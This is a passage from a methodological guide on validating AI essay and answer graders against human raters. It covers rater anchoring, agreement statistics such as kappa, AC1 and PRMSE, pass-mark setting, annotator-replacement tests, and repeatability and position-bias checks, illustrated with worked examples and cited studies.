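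Agreement among raters doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues report that their five raters agreed closely, but all five had seen the same score and explanation. This design also doesn't measure how often two people would independently give the same score, which is the baseline for judging an AI grader.

Asking raters whether a score is reasonable still takes little effort and can find gross errors. An objection is more informative than an endorsement because the rater made it despite being anchored by the AI's score, and Arunan and colleagues sensibly asked for a reason with each objection. A team that uses this design could test its raters by secretly moving some of the AI's scores up or down by two points. If raters accept half of the altered scores, their approval of the real ones is little evidence that those scores are accurate.

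A team can often make blind scoring easier instead of giving it up. Raters could give only the overall score, or score every quality on a smaller part of the sample. They could also record a blind score first, then see the AI's score and comment on it. The team would use the blind scores to measure agreement and the comments to find out what went wrong.

### Rating the final result

Many AI graders make several decisions to reach a result, and raters need to check the result as well as each step. If a grader makes two decisions in a row and gets each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, both will be right only 81% of the time. Small errors can also add up. A grader that scores each of four criteria one mark too low is within one mark on each criterion, but its total is four marks too low.

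In Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, one judge decided whether a model's description matched its hidden behaviour. If it did, another judge decided whether the description was broad ("I tend to say things that are not true") or narrow (repeating particular examples from training). If it didn't, the researchers used a further series of prompts to decide whether the model had made up a behaviour. They reasoned that the combined labels could be wrong even if most of the individual decisions were correct, so they had people rate the labels behind the published figures.

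The four people and two AI models that rated the same material checked the broad and narrow labels. They could also answer that a description did not report the hidden behaviour, and they did so in 23% of their judgments, even though the first judge had accepted all of these descriptions. The researchers would have missed these errors if they had asked only "broad or narrow?" Overall, the raters confirmed only about 30% of the "broad" labels.

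The check on made-up behaviours was less complete. Raters looked only at descriptions the first judge had rejected, and the researchers kept the first judge's rejection rate when they recalculated the results. Any errors in that rate therefore remain in the revised figures.

For a school, the final result is whatever affects the pupil, such as a grade. If the AI grader marks argument, evidence and spelling separately and software converts the total into a grade, the school should convert the raters' marks the same way so that it can compare grades as well as the separate marks.

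### Settling disagreements

The team should measure agreement before the raters discuss their scores. Suppose two raters gave the same grade to 280 of 400 essays, then discussed the other 120 until they agreed on all of them. The final file would show perfect agreement instead of the original 70%.

What to do next depends on why the raters disagreed:

- If someone made a slip, such as missing the last page, a third person can score the essay blind. The team can then use the median of the three scores.
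- If the rubric was unclear, the team should rewrite it and have raters rescore every item that the new wording affects. Rescoring only the disputed items isn't enough, because on others the raters may have agreed by luck or for different reasons.
- If both scores are defensible, the team should record that fact instead of forcing a single answer.

Whoever settles a disagreement between raters should not see the AI's score. Otherwise the reference ratings for the hardest items may move towards the AI's, and the grader will look more accurate than it is.

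Tied votes need a rule as well. Kutsyk and Zieliński left out items on which a group of raters tied, and the volunteers tied on 18 of the 100 items where they judged whether a description matched. Leaving out ties removes some of the hardest items, which can make the grader look more accurate than it is. Having an odd number of raters for every item prevents ties on yes-or-no questions.

Individual ratings remain useful after the team combines them. A majority verdict of "pass" could come from a 3–0 or 2–1 vote, and an AI grader that disagrees with a unanimous panel has made a more obvious mistake than one that disagrees with a split panel. The team also needs the individual ratings to check whether one rater is unusually harsh and to calculate how well the raters agree.

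### When more than one rating is right

Some disagreements remain after the team has corrected the slips and clarified the rubric. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a later version of the work on items with no single right rating. Their main concern is forced choice, the usual format, in which a rater must pick exactly one answer.

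Suppose raters have to decide whether a sarcastic remark is toxic. Of these raters, 20% think "toxic" is the only reasonable answer, 30% think "not toxic" is, and 50% think either could be right. If a fifth of the undecided group picks "toxic" when forced to choose, 30% of all raters call the remark toxic. If four-fifths of the group picks it, 60% do. The majority verdict therefore depends on how the undecided raters choose, even when everyone's opinion of the remark stays the same.

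Forced choice can therefore make the wrong AI judge look better. Suppose most raters think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable answers for a set of ambiguous remarks, but tend to pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A also accepts both answers, but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge B accepts only "not toxic". Judge B will match the raters' forced choices more often, although judge A's view is closer to theirs.

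Instead of having raters pick a single answer (forced choice), a team can collect response sets, in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. In the largest gap they found, the judge that looked best under forced choice performed 31% worse than the one they selected with response sets. That gap is not typical, but it is big enough to change which judge a team chooses.

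An earlier version by Guerdan and colleagues describes a simpler fix for yes-or-no questions, which is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. On a five-point scale, a rater could tick both 3 and 4. Unlike raters who are asked whether the AI's score is reasonable, these raters commit to a range before seeing any AI score, so it can't anchor them. The team should still watch for raters who tick nearly everything to save effort.

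Response sets still leave a decision to make. In the sarcastic-remark example, 70% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, and someone has to decide whether that is enough to remove the remark. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy choice. An exam board faces a similar choice because each pupil needs one mark. Its senior examiners can decide which reading of the rubric counts, but the board should keep the original ratings to see how often they had to do so.

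### Cost, fatigue and the limits of human ratings

Expert time is usually the largest cost. Suppose three teachers each mark 400 essays at five minutes an essay, which takes 100 hours in total. Training each teacher for four hours adds 12 hours, and a senior examiner who spends six minutes on each of 80 disputed essays adds 8. The total is 120 hours, or £3,600 at £30 an hour. Using two teachers instead of three would save about 37 hours, but the senior examiner would then have to settle every disagreement without a third opinion.

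Short, simple items take much less time to score. Morabito and colleagues' raters needed one to two minutes per submission, so three people could score 54 submissions on each of the three tasks in about 8 to 11 hours altogether. By contrast, Arunan and colleagues report that 12 experts spent about 560 hours reviewing the questions and answers in *RobustMAD*. If blind scoring took five minutes per answer, two people could have scored all 370 sampled answers in about 62 hours between them, or 11% of that time. The work would have been tedious, as the researchers feared, but short compared with the expert review.

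Specialists are harder to recruit because there may be too few of them, whatever the budget. If only two people in a company can tell whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon, the team could have them score the technical answers and give the rest to trained generalists. Both groups should score some of the same items so the team can check whether the generalists miss things. Unpaid volunteers may not finish the work. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's study of broad and narrow descriptions, the volunteers' ratings could be compared with the judge's on only 9 of 69 items.

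Tired raters become careless, and if everyone scores the essays in the same order, the last ones will get the least reliable ratings. Short sessions and a different random order for each rater reduce this problem. Repeating a few essays without warning will show whether raters still score them as they did at the start.

Even attentive raters may disagree too much for their ratings to show much about the grader. Morabito and colleagues' raters scored the acronyms partly on how funny they were, and the average correlation between two raters was only 0.23. GPT-5's correlation with the average of the three raters was 0.16. The corresponding figures were 0.28 and 0.17 for the messages to an employer, and 0.39 and 0.58 for the images. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and that human agreement sets the practical limit for a grader.

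That comparison makes GPT-5's result look better than it is. An average of three scores contains less random error than any one of them, so a good grader should match the average better than one person matches another. This is also why GPT-5 could exceed the supposed limit on the images. If the correlation between two raters is r and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of an average of k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For the acronyms this gives 0.47, and the highest correlation to expect, even from a perfect grader, is the square root of that, about 0.68. GPT-5's 0.16 is far below this, even allowing for the small sample, so the subjectivity of humour explains only part of the poor result.

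More raters per item would raise the limit. With ten raters instead of three, the reliability of the average acronym score would rise from 0.47 to about 0.74. But if the raters disagree because the rubric is vague, clarifying it will usually help more than adding seven raters, and cost less.

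## Measuring agreement and setting the pass mark

Once the raters have finished, the team has two sets of scores for the same work, one from people and one from the AI grader. The team must then decide how to measure the agreement between them and how much agreement is enough, and either choice can determine whether the grader passes.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a teacher and an AI grader each pass or fail the same 200 answers:

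| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Teacher fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of answers. Here it is (150 + 20)/200, or 85%.

The grader agreed with the teacher on 85% of the 200 answers, but a grader that passed every answer unread would have agreed on 80%, because the teacher passed 160 of them. The 85% also doesn't show where the mistakes are. If the teacher's verdicts are correct, the grader's sensitivity (the share of passing answers that it passes) is 150/160, or 0.94, but its specificity (the share of failing answers that it fails) is 20/40, or 0.50. If these were a chatbot's answers and "fail" meant "harmful", the grader would pass half of the harmful ones.

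Cohen's kappa adjusts percentage agreement for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The teacher passes 80% of the answers and the AI grader passes 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the answers and both fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, so chance agreement is 71%. Their observed agreement is also 85%, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative means worse than chance. The grader that passes everything gets 0. Norman and colleagues also found gaps between raw and chance-corrected agreement in their study of 21 judges.

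These figures are less precise than they look. With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about 0.31 to 0.65. The specificity depends on only 40 answers, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

### When one verdict is much more common

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose a safety grader flags 90% of harmful answers and clears 90% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on two test sets, one with many harmful answers and one with few:

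| Measure | 50% of answers harmful | 5% of answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of flagged answers that are harmful | 90% | 32% |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises from 50% to 82% when nearly every answer is harmless. The grader is no worse, so kappas from test sets with different mixes of harmful and harmless answers are not directly comparable. The lower kappa still reflects a practical problem, because about two-thirds of the grader's flags are false alarms when harmful answers are rare.

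Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. In the 200-answer example, π is 0.825, so chance agreement is 0.29 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or 0.79. AC2 adapts AC1 to rating scales by giving partial credit for near misses. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend AC2 when most ratings fall at one end of the scale. They studied AI judges of legal search tools at Bloomberg Law, where some faults, such as invented facts, were rare.

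AC1 can be misleading because it stays high when one verdict dominates. The grader that passes all 200 answers without reading them gets an AC1 of 0.76, almost as high as the real grader's 0.79. A team that needs its grader to catch failing work shouldn't rely on AC1 alone.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose a measure for developers who use a judge to compare models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.72 in the 200-answer example. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing:

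J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J shows how much a judge shrinks the differences between models. If a chatbot's true pass rate is x, the judge reports a pass rate of sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). When x rises by 10 percentage points, the reported rate rises by J times 10 points. The grader in the 200-answer example has a J of 0.44. If it scored two chatbots with true pass rates of 80% and 70%, it would report about 85% and 81%. (A team that knows these error rates can correct the reported figures.)

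In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges checked 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 of these and wrongly flagged 133 other answers. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B was right more often overall (90% of the time, against 85%), but judge A had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81, against 0.75). The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. The simulated judges' error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so the advantage among real judges could be larger or smaller.

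Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which doesn't suit every use. Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms. A team that has people review every flag might reasonably prefer judge B. Collot and colleagues also reject kappa for this job, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. This argument is fair for a carefully checked set of policy violations but weaker for essays, where the reference ratings also contain errors.

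### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa counts a 3 and a 0 as equally wrong when the person gave a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa fixes this by squaring the gap between the two scores, so an error of one mark counts as 1, two marks as 4 and four marks as 16:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose a teacher marks essays from 0 to 4 and gives equal numbers of them 0, 1, 2 and 3. The AI grader gives every essay one mark more. One essay at each level is enough for the calculation:

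| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The average squared gap is 1. Pairing each of the teacher's four scores with each of the AI's four gives the gap expected by chance. The 16 squared gaps add up to 56, an average of 3.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

The correlation between these two sets of scores is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores any constant difference. But the grader never gave an essay the same mark as the teacher, and plain kappa is −0.23. A team that reported only the correlation would miss an error that could move every pupil up a grade. The shift lowers weighted kappa only to 0.71, which still looks respectable.

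Weighted kappa also depends on the spread of the scores. If the teacher had given half the essays a 1 and the other half a 2, the same one-mark error would produce a weighted kappa of only 0.33. The same grader can therefore look better on a class of very mixed ability than on a class of similar pupils.

In the Bloomberg Law study, these measures diverged widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same score as people 56% of the time. Its plain kappa was 0.35, but its AC2 with quadratic weights was 0.78, probably in large part because the weighted measure gives credit for near misses and plain kappa doesn't. An older model, LLaMA2-70B, matched people only 26% of the time and had a kappa of 0.07. But its rank correlation, which measures whether two raters put items in the same order, was 0.68, close to GPT-4o's 0.73. A team could have used LLaMA2-70B to sort documents by relevance but not to decide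 which ones met a fixed standard. Both models are now old, but the measures could diverge in the same way for a new one.

Two other measures suit larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn at random from the whole collection. For categories, a difference is 0 or 1, and for numerical marks it is usually the squared gap. In the 200-answer example, alpha is 0.48, the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items.

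The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pieces of work:

intraclass correlation = V(work) / (V(work) + V(rater) + V(error))

V(work) is the variance between pieces of work, V(rater) is the variance caused by some raters being harsher than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation includes all three, while the consistency version leaves out V(rater) and so ignores differences in harshness. In the shifted essay scores, V(work) is 1.25, V(rater) is 0.5 and V(error) is 0, so absolute agreement is 1.25/1.75, or 0.71, and consistency is 1. The 0.71 matches weighted kappa because, as Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973, the two measures are equivalent. Reports should name the version they use, since an "intraclass correlation of 1" could describe a grader that gives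 every essay one mark too many.

### Allowing for errors in the human scores

A careless human score lowers all these measures, even when the AI's score is right. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE, allows for this. It measures how well the AI grader predicts the human true score, which is the average that a piece of work would get from an unlimited number of raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

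Nobody can observe a true score, but a team can estimate both parts of the formula if two people have scored at least some of the work. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1.0 and the correlation between two raters is 0.8. The true scores then have a variance of 0.8, and rater error accounts for the other 0.2. If the average squared gap between the AI's score and one person's score is 0.4, subtracting the rater error leaves 0.2 as the AI's error in predicting the true score. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. Without correcting for rater error, it would be 1 − 0.4/1.0, or 0.60.

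A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the grader does no better than giving every essay the average mark. "True" is a technical term here, so if all the raters overvalue long essays, the true scores for those essays will be too high.

PRMSE can differ sharply from weighted kappa. If the teacher's marks in the shifted example had no random error, PRMSE would be only 0.20, compared with a weighted kappa of 0.71. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions a real test question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a PRMSE of 0.25. The average AI and human scores were almost the same, so a constant shift can't explain that gap. A team that has double-marked work should calculate both measures, as *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*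 (2026) does. That paper also suggests comparing the grader's PRMSE with a second human rater's.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the type of score and on who rated what:

| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Verdicts that are about equally common, as in most pairwise comparisons |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Pass-or-fail verdicts, especially when one kind of error is worse |
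| Balanced accuracy or Youden's J | Choosing a judge to compare models' pass rates |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories |
| Gwet's AC1 or AC2 | Very uneven ratings, alongside a measure of how well the grader finds the rare ones |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two raters and an ordered scale, alongside the difference in average scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Three or more raters, or missing ratings |
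| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks, when the same raters score everything |
| PRMSE | Numerical marks, when at least some work has two human scores |

Most teams will need more than one measure of agreement. The Texas Education Agency, for example, included exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures in a 2024 study of combined human and automated scoring.

### Fixed pass marks

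The best-known pass marks in educational testing come from Williamson and colleagues. As Casabianca and colleagues report them, an automated scoring system should meet three conditions:

- Its quadratic weighted kappa or correlation with human scores is at least 0.70.
- Its weighted kappa with a person is less than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two people.
- Its average score differs from the human average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

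The reason for setting the pass mark at a correlation of 0.70 is that automated scores then account for about half the variance in human scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. Half is a convenient cutoff, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it is safe for pupils.

Using all three conditions is much better than using the first alone. The grader that gave every essay one extra mark passes the first condition with a weighted kappa of 0.71, but its average is about 0.9 standard deviations too high, six times the limit in the third condition. The second condition matters when people agree closely. If two raters have a weighted kappa of 0.85, an AI grader with 0.73 passes the first condition but fails the second. Williamson and colleagues meant these conditions for a grader used as a second marker, so a grader that works alone should face a stricter test.

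PRMSE had no established pass mark, so Casabianca and colleagues tried to find out how low it could fall before test results changed. They used scores from 11,532 pupils on an English test for schoolchildren and focused on one writing question, which asked pupils to describe a picture. The automated scores for this question had an excellent PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers made these scores worse in three ways, by adding random noise, shifting the average and changing the spread, and recalculated the pupils' results each time.

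The effect of noise in the automated scores depended on how much the question counted. In the full test, the question was worth less than 5% of the available points. Even when noise cut its PRMSE to 0.46, 97% of pupils got the same performance level as they would have from human scoring. In a shortened test, where the question was worth almost 9%, 90% of pupils got the same level with the noisy scores, compared with 99% with the original automated scores.

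They suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, based on these results. Below it, a testing programme would need separate evidence for the automated scores, such as correlations with other measures of the same skill. Above about 0.95, influences absent from the human scores can have little effect on the automated ones. Between these two values, the decision should depend on the stakes and on how much of the final result the grader determines.

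This guidance comes from one question on one test, and a PRMSE just below 0.70 was not always harmful. When the researchers lowered the PRMSE to 0.68 by widening the spread of scores, 99% of pupils on the shortened test kept their level. When they lowered it to 0.66 by shifting the average, only 92% did. Still, if an AI grader marks the only essay in a course, a PRMSE of 0.75 would be hard to defend.

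Researchers often use verbal labels instead of pass marks. The most common set comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary. The labels do not adjust for the stakes, the mix of scores or the sample size. The kappa of 0.48 in the 200-answer example counts as "moderate", but its confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial". The safety grader described earlier would be "substantial" on one test set and "moderate" on the other, even though its error rates are the same on both. The labels may help a reader who is new to kappa, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to use a grader.

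### Comparing the AI grader with individual people

Another approach is to require the AI grader to do about as well as a person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. At least three people rate the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. Suppose three experienced teachers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each mark 100 essays. The test then has six steps:

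1. Set Ana's marks aside. For each essay, work out how closely her mark and the AI's mark match those of Ben and Chloe.
2. Count the results. Say the AI is closer on 22 essays, Ana is closer on 24, and they tie on 54. The AI is at least as good as Ana on 76% of the essays, and she is at least as good as the AI on 78%.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because AI marking is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.10 for crowd workers, who do small tasks online. Ana's 78% becomes 58%.
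4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's 76% is significantly higher than 58%. In this example the p-value is about 0.005, so the AI "wins" against Ana.
5. Do the same for Ben and then for Chloe, using a stricter standard of significance to allow for the repeated tests. (Calderon and colleagues recommend a method called the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.)
6. Pass the AI grader if it wins against at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

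The allowance lets a grader pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace. In the example, the AI won with an allowance of 0.20 although Ana was slightly better. With an allowance of 0.10, the p-value would be about 0.12 and the AI would not win. When Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances with four models, nearly all of them passed on every dataset when the allowance was above 0.30, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

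The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most. That may suit a research team with a fixed budget, but it is harder to justify in an exam, where the board saves money but grading errors affect the pupils. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a team can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason. An exam board could set the allowance at or near zero, but would then need more essays to show that a good grader meets the standard.

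Uneven scores can distort this test too. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, people gave 89% of summaries the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model, also gave mostly top marks and did far better than stronger models on this quality. Yet across the whole collection, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores and testing each quality separately.

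The test also requires the same people to rate a common set of items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that lets different people rate different items, as long as each item has at least three human ratings. A computer draws a random sample of items and three human ratings of each, then replaces one of the three with the AI's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human ratings and for the mixed ones, and repeats this several hundred times. The AI passes if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than a tenth. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

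Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The results depended heavily on the task. All 11 models tested on the sentiment of restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was very high (an alpha of 0.90). One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test's decisions. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

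A poor AI grader can pass a comparison with human raters if the raters are weak too. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak raters for this reason, and they want every report to include the agreement among the raters. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using their test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Even 0.2 is very low for an exam, and raters who agreed so little would need a better rubric before anyone tested an AI grader against them.

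Human evaluations can contradict each other. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) describes two teams that repeated the same human evaluation of three kinds of explanation for fact-checks. The correlation between the teams' average rankings was −0.48. That figure is very rough because there were only three kinds to rank, but an AI grader that matched one team's results would have failed against the other's.

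A grader can also pass by agreeing with the majority of raters while consistently misjudging what a smaller group thinks. If both groups' views matter, as they may when rating offensive remarks, Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately for each group. A relative test, which checks that the grader is about as good as the raters, works best alongside a fixed minimum that ensures the raters are good enough.

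### Setting the pass mark in advance

The team should choose its measures and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever figure supports the decision it wants. In the 200-answer example, a team that wanted to use the grader could report 85% agreement or an AC1 of 0.79, while a team that disliked it could report a kappa of 0.48 or a specificity of 0.50. All four figures are correct. People may choose selectively without meaning to, because they check surprising results more closely than expected ones.

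Exam organisations already apply this rule to human markers. ETS requires raters to show that they can score to a set level of accuracy before they mark real work, and it would make little sense to be more lenient with an AI grader.

A written pass mark should state the limits and how to apply them. For pass-or-fail marking, it might read: "The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 0.90 for the grader's sensitivity and above 0.80 for its specificity. The same limits apply to pupils who write in a second language. If the kappa between two teachers is below 0.60, we will revise the rubric and collect new ratings before judging the grader."

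Using the lower end of the interval stops a grader from passing by luck on a small sample. With 40 failing answers, the grader would have to fail about 37 to show that its specificity is above 0.80, although failing 33 would bring the raw figure above 0.80. The team can calculate the required number before collecting any ratings. If it expects too few failing answers for a good grader to have a fair chance of passing, it can oversample them or rate more work.

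If a team discovers a genuine mistake in its plan, such as a measure that doesn't suit the scale, it can change the plan. But it should publish the result under the original rule and its reason for the change, then test the grader on fresh work under the new rule.

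## Testing one AI grader for inconsistency and bias

An AI grader can meet its agreement threshold and still favour whichever answer comes first, or mark one group of pupils too harshly. An average over the whole validation set can hide both faults, so a team has to test for each separately. Many of the tests compare the grader's scores only with one another, so a team can run them without new human ratings, including on work outside the validation set.

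### Repeating the same item

The first test is to have the AI grade the same work several times without changing anything. The results also serve as a baseline for the other tests. If 4% of essays change grade on a plain repeat and 5% change grade in a rewording test, the second test shows almost no effect from rewording.

Two settings can distort the result. Some software uses caching, which means it stores a model's reply and returns it whenever the same request comes in. This makes any grader look perfectly consistent, so the team has to switch caching off. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing its words, so the team should run the test at the temperature it plans to use for real grading.

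In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times on the same items and measured how well each agreed with itself. On SummaC, where a judge decides whether a summary is true to its source, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

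Norman and colleagues found much better repeatability in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine companies, using MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons), JudgeBench (350) and RewardBench (2,981). The judges they tested for repeatability had alphas from 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench. Most of these models were newer, but the settings also differed. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, while Haldar and Hockenmaier let their models choose words with some randomness.

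A temperature of 0 makes a grader more repeatable but not more accurate. With randomness off, Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges had balanced accuracies of 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2% on SummaC, all slightly below their averages for a single random run. Taking the majority verdict of three random runs raised the figures by 1.4 to 3 percentage points, to 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%, but tripled the grading cost.

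Recent models can give the same essay the same mark almost every time. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, includes a test in which three models re-marked 100 essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

An AI grader can give consistent overall marks but inconsistent marks on individual criteria. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 15 bioscience essays five times each. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.82 for the overall mark but only 0.50 for credibility, one of the seven criteria. A school that shows pupils their marks on each criterion should test whether the grader marks each criterion consistently.

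Three runs are usually enough to estimate a grader's overall repeatability. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten and found no significant difference. Identifying which items get inconsistent grades takes more runs. If a grader passes a borderline essay on 80% of runs, three runs will all give the same verdict, and so miss the inconsistency, 52% of the time. Ten runs would miss it 11% of the time.

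### Swapping the order

If the grader compares two answers, the team should run every pair in both orders. Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs in both orders. In 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times, in 15 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 5 it picks whichever comes second. Its flip rate, the share of pairs in which the verdict depends on the order, is 20%. The first-placed answer wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%. Position bias is the difference between that share and 50%, here 5 percentage points.

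A team needs both figures, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the position bias. Six of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study show how far the two can diverge:

| Judge | Test-retest (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
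| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

MiniMax M2.7 has almost no position bias, yet nearly one in five of its verdicts flipped when the order of the answers was swapped. Some of those flips are probably ordinary inconsistency, since it was also the least repeatable judge. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate tripled on JudgeBench, where the pairs are harder, so a low flip rate on easy pairs is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

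Norman and colleagues use the term "consistency–bias paradox" for a test-retest score above 0.95 combined with a position bias above 0.10. They found it in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But their figures are hard to reconcile. If a judge must pick one of two answers, its position bias can't exceed half its flip rate. Qwen's flip rate of 18.9% allows a bias of at most 0.095, about half the published 0.192.

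Ties could explain the mismatch. MT-Bench lets judges declare a tie, but the published formula for position bias doesn't say how to count one. If ties stay in the total, a judge that has no position preference and declares a tie in 25% of comparisons would pick the first answer 37.5% of the time and get a bias score of 0.125. The published scores may therefore partly reflect how often each judge declares a tie. Qwen 3 8B still had the highest flip rate of the judges tested for flips on MT-Bench. The evidence of bias is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its flip rate was about the same as that of Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.3%), which had a bias score of only 0.041.

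Order can also matter when a grader marks one essay at a time. Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 essays that human markers had given an average mark of 66.1. With only the rubric, GPT-4o's average was 1.2 marks above the human average and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 below it. When the researchers entered the essays one after another in a single chat, the averages were 7.1 and 7.3 marks above the human average. They didn't analyse how the marks changed from one essay to the next, so it isn't clear whether the marks rose during the chat or were high from the start. Starting a new chat for each essay avoids the problem. A team that has to grade in batches should shuffle the essays and check whether their marks change.

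### Rewording the prompt

Small edits to a prompt should make no difference to the scores. Choi and colleagues tested this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. Here it separates the quality of the work from the effect of the prompt. The probability that a judge gives an item a score of at least k is:

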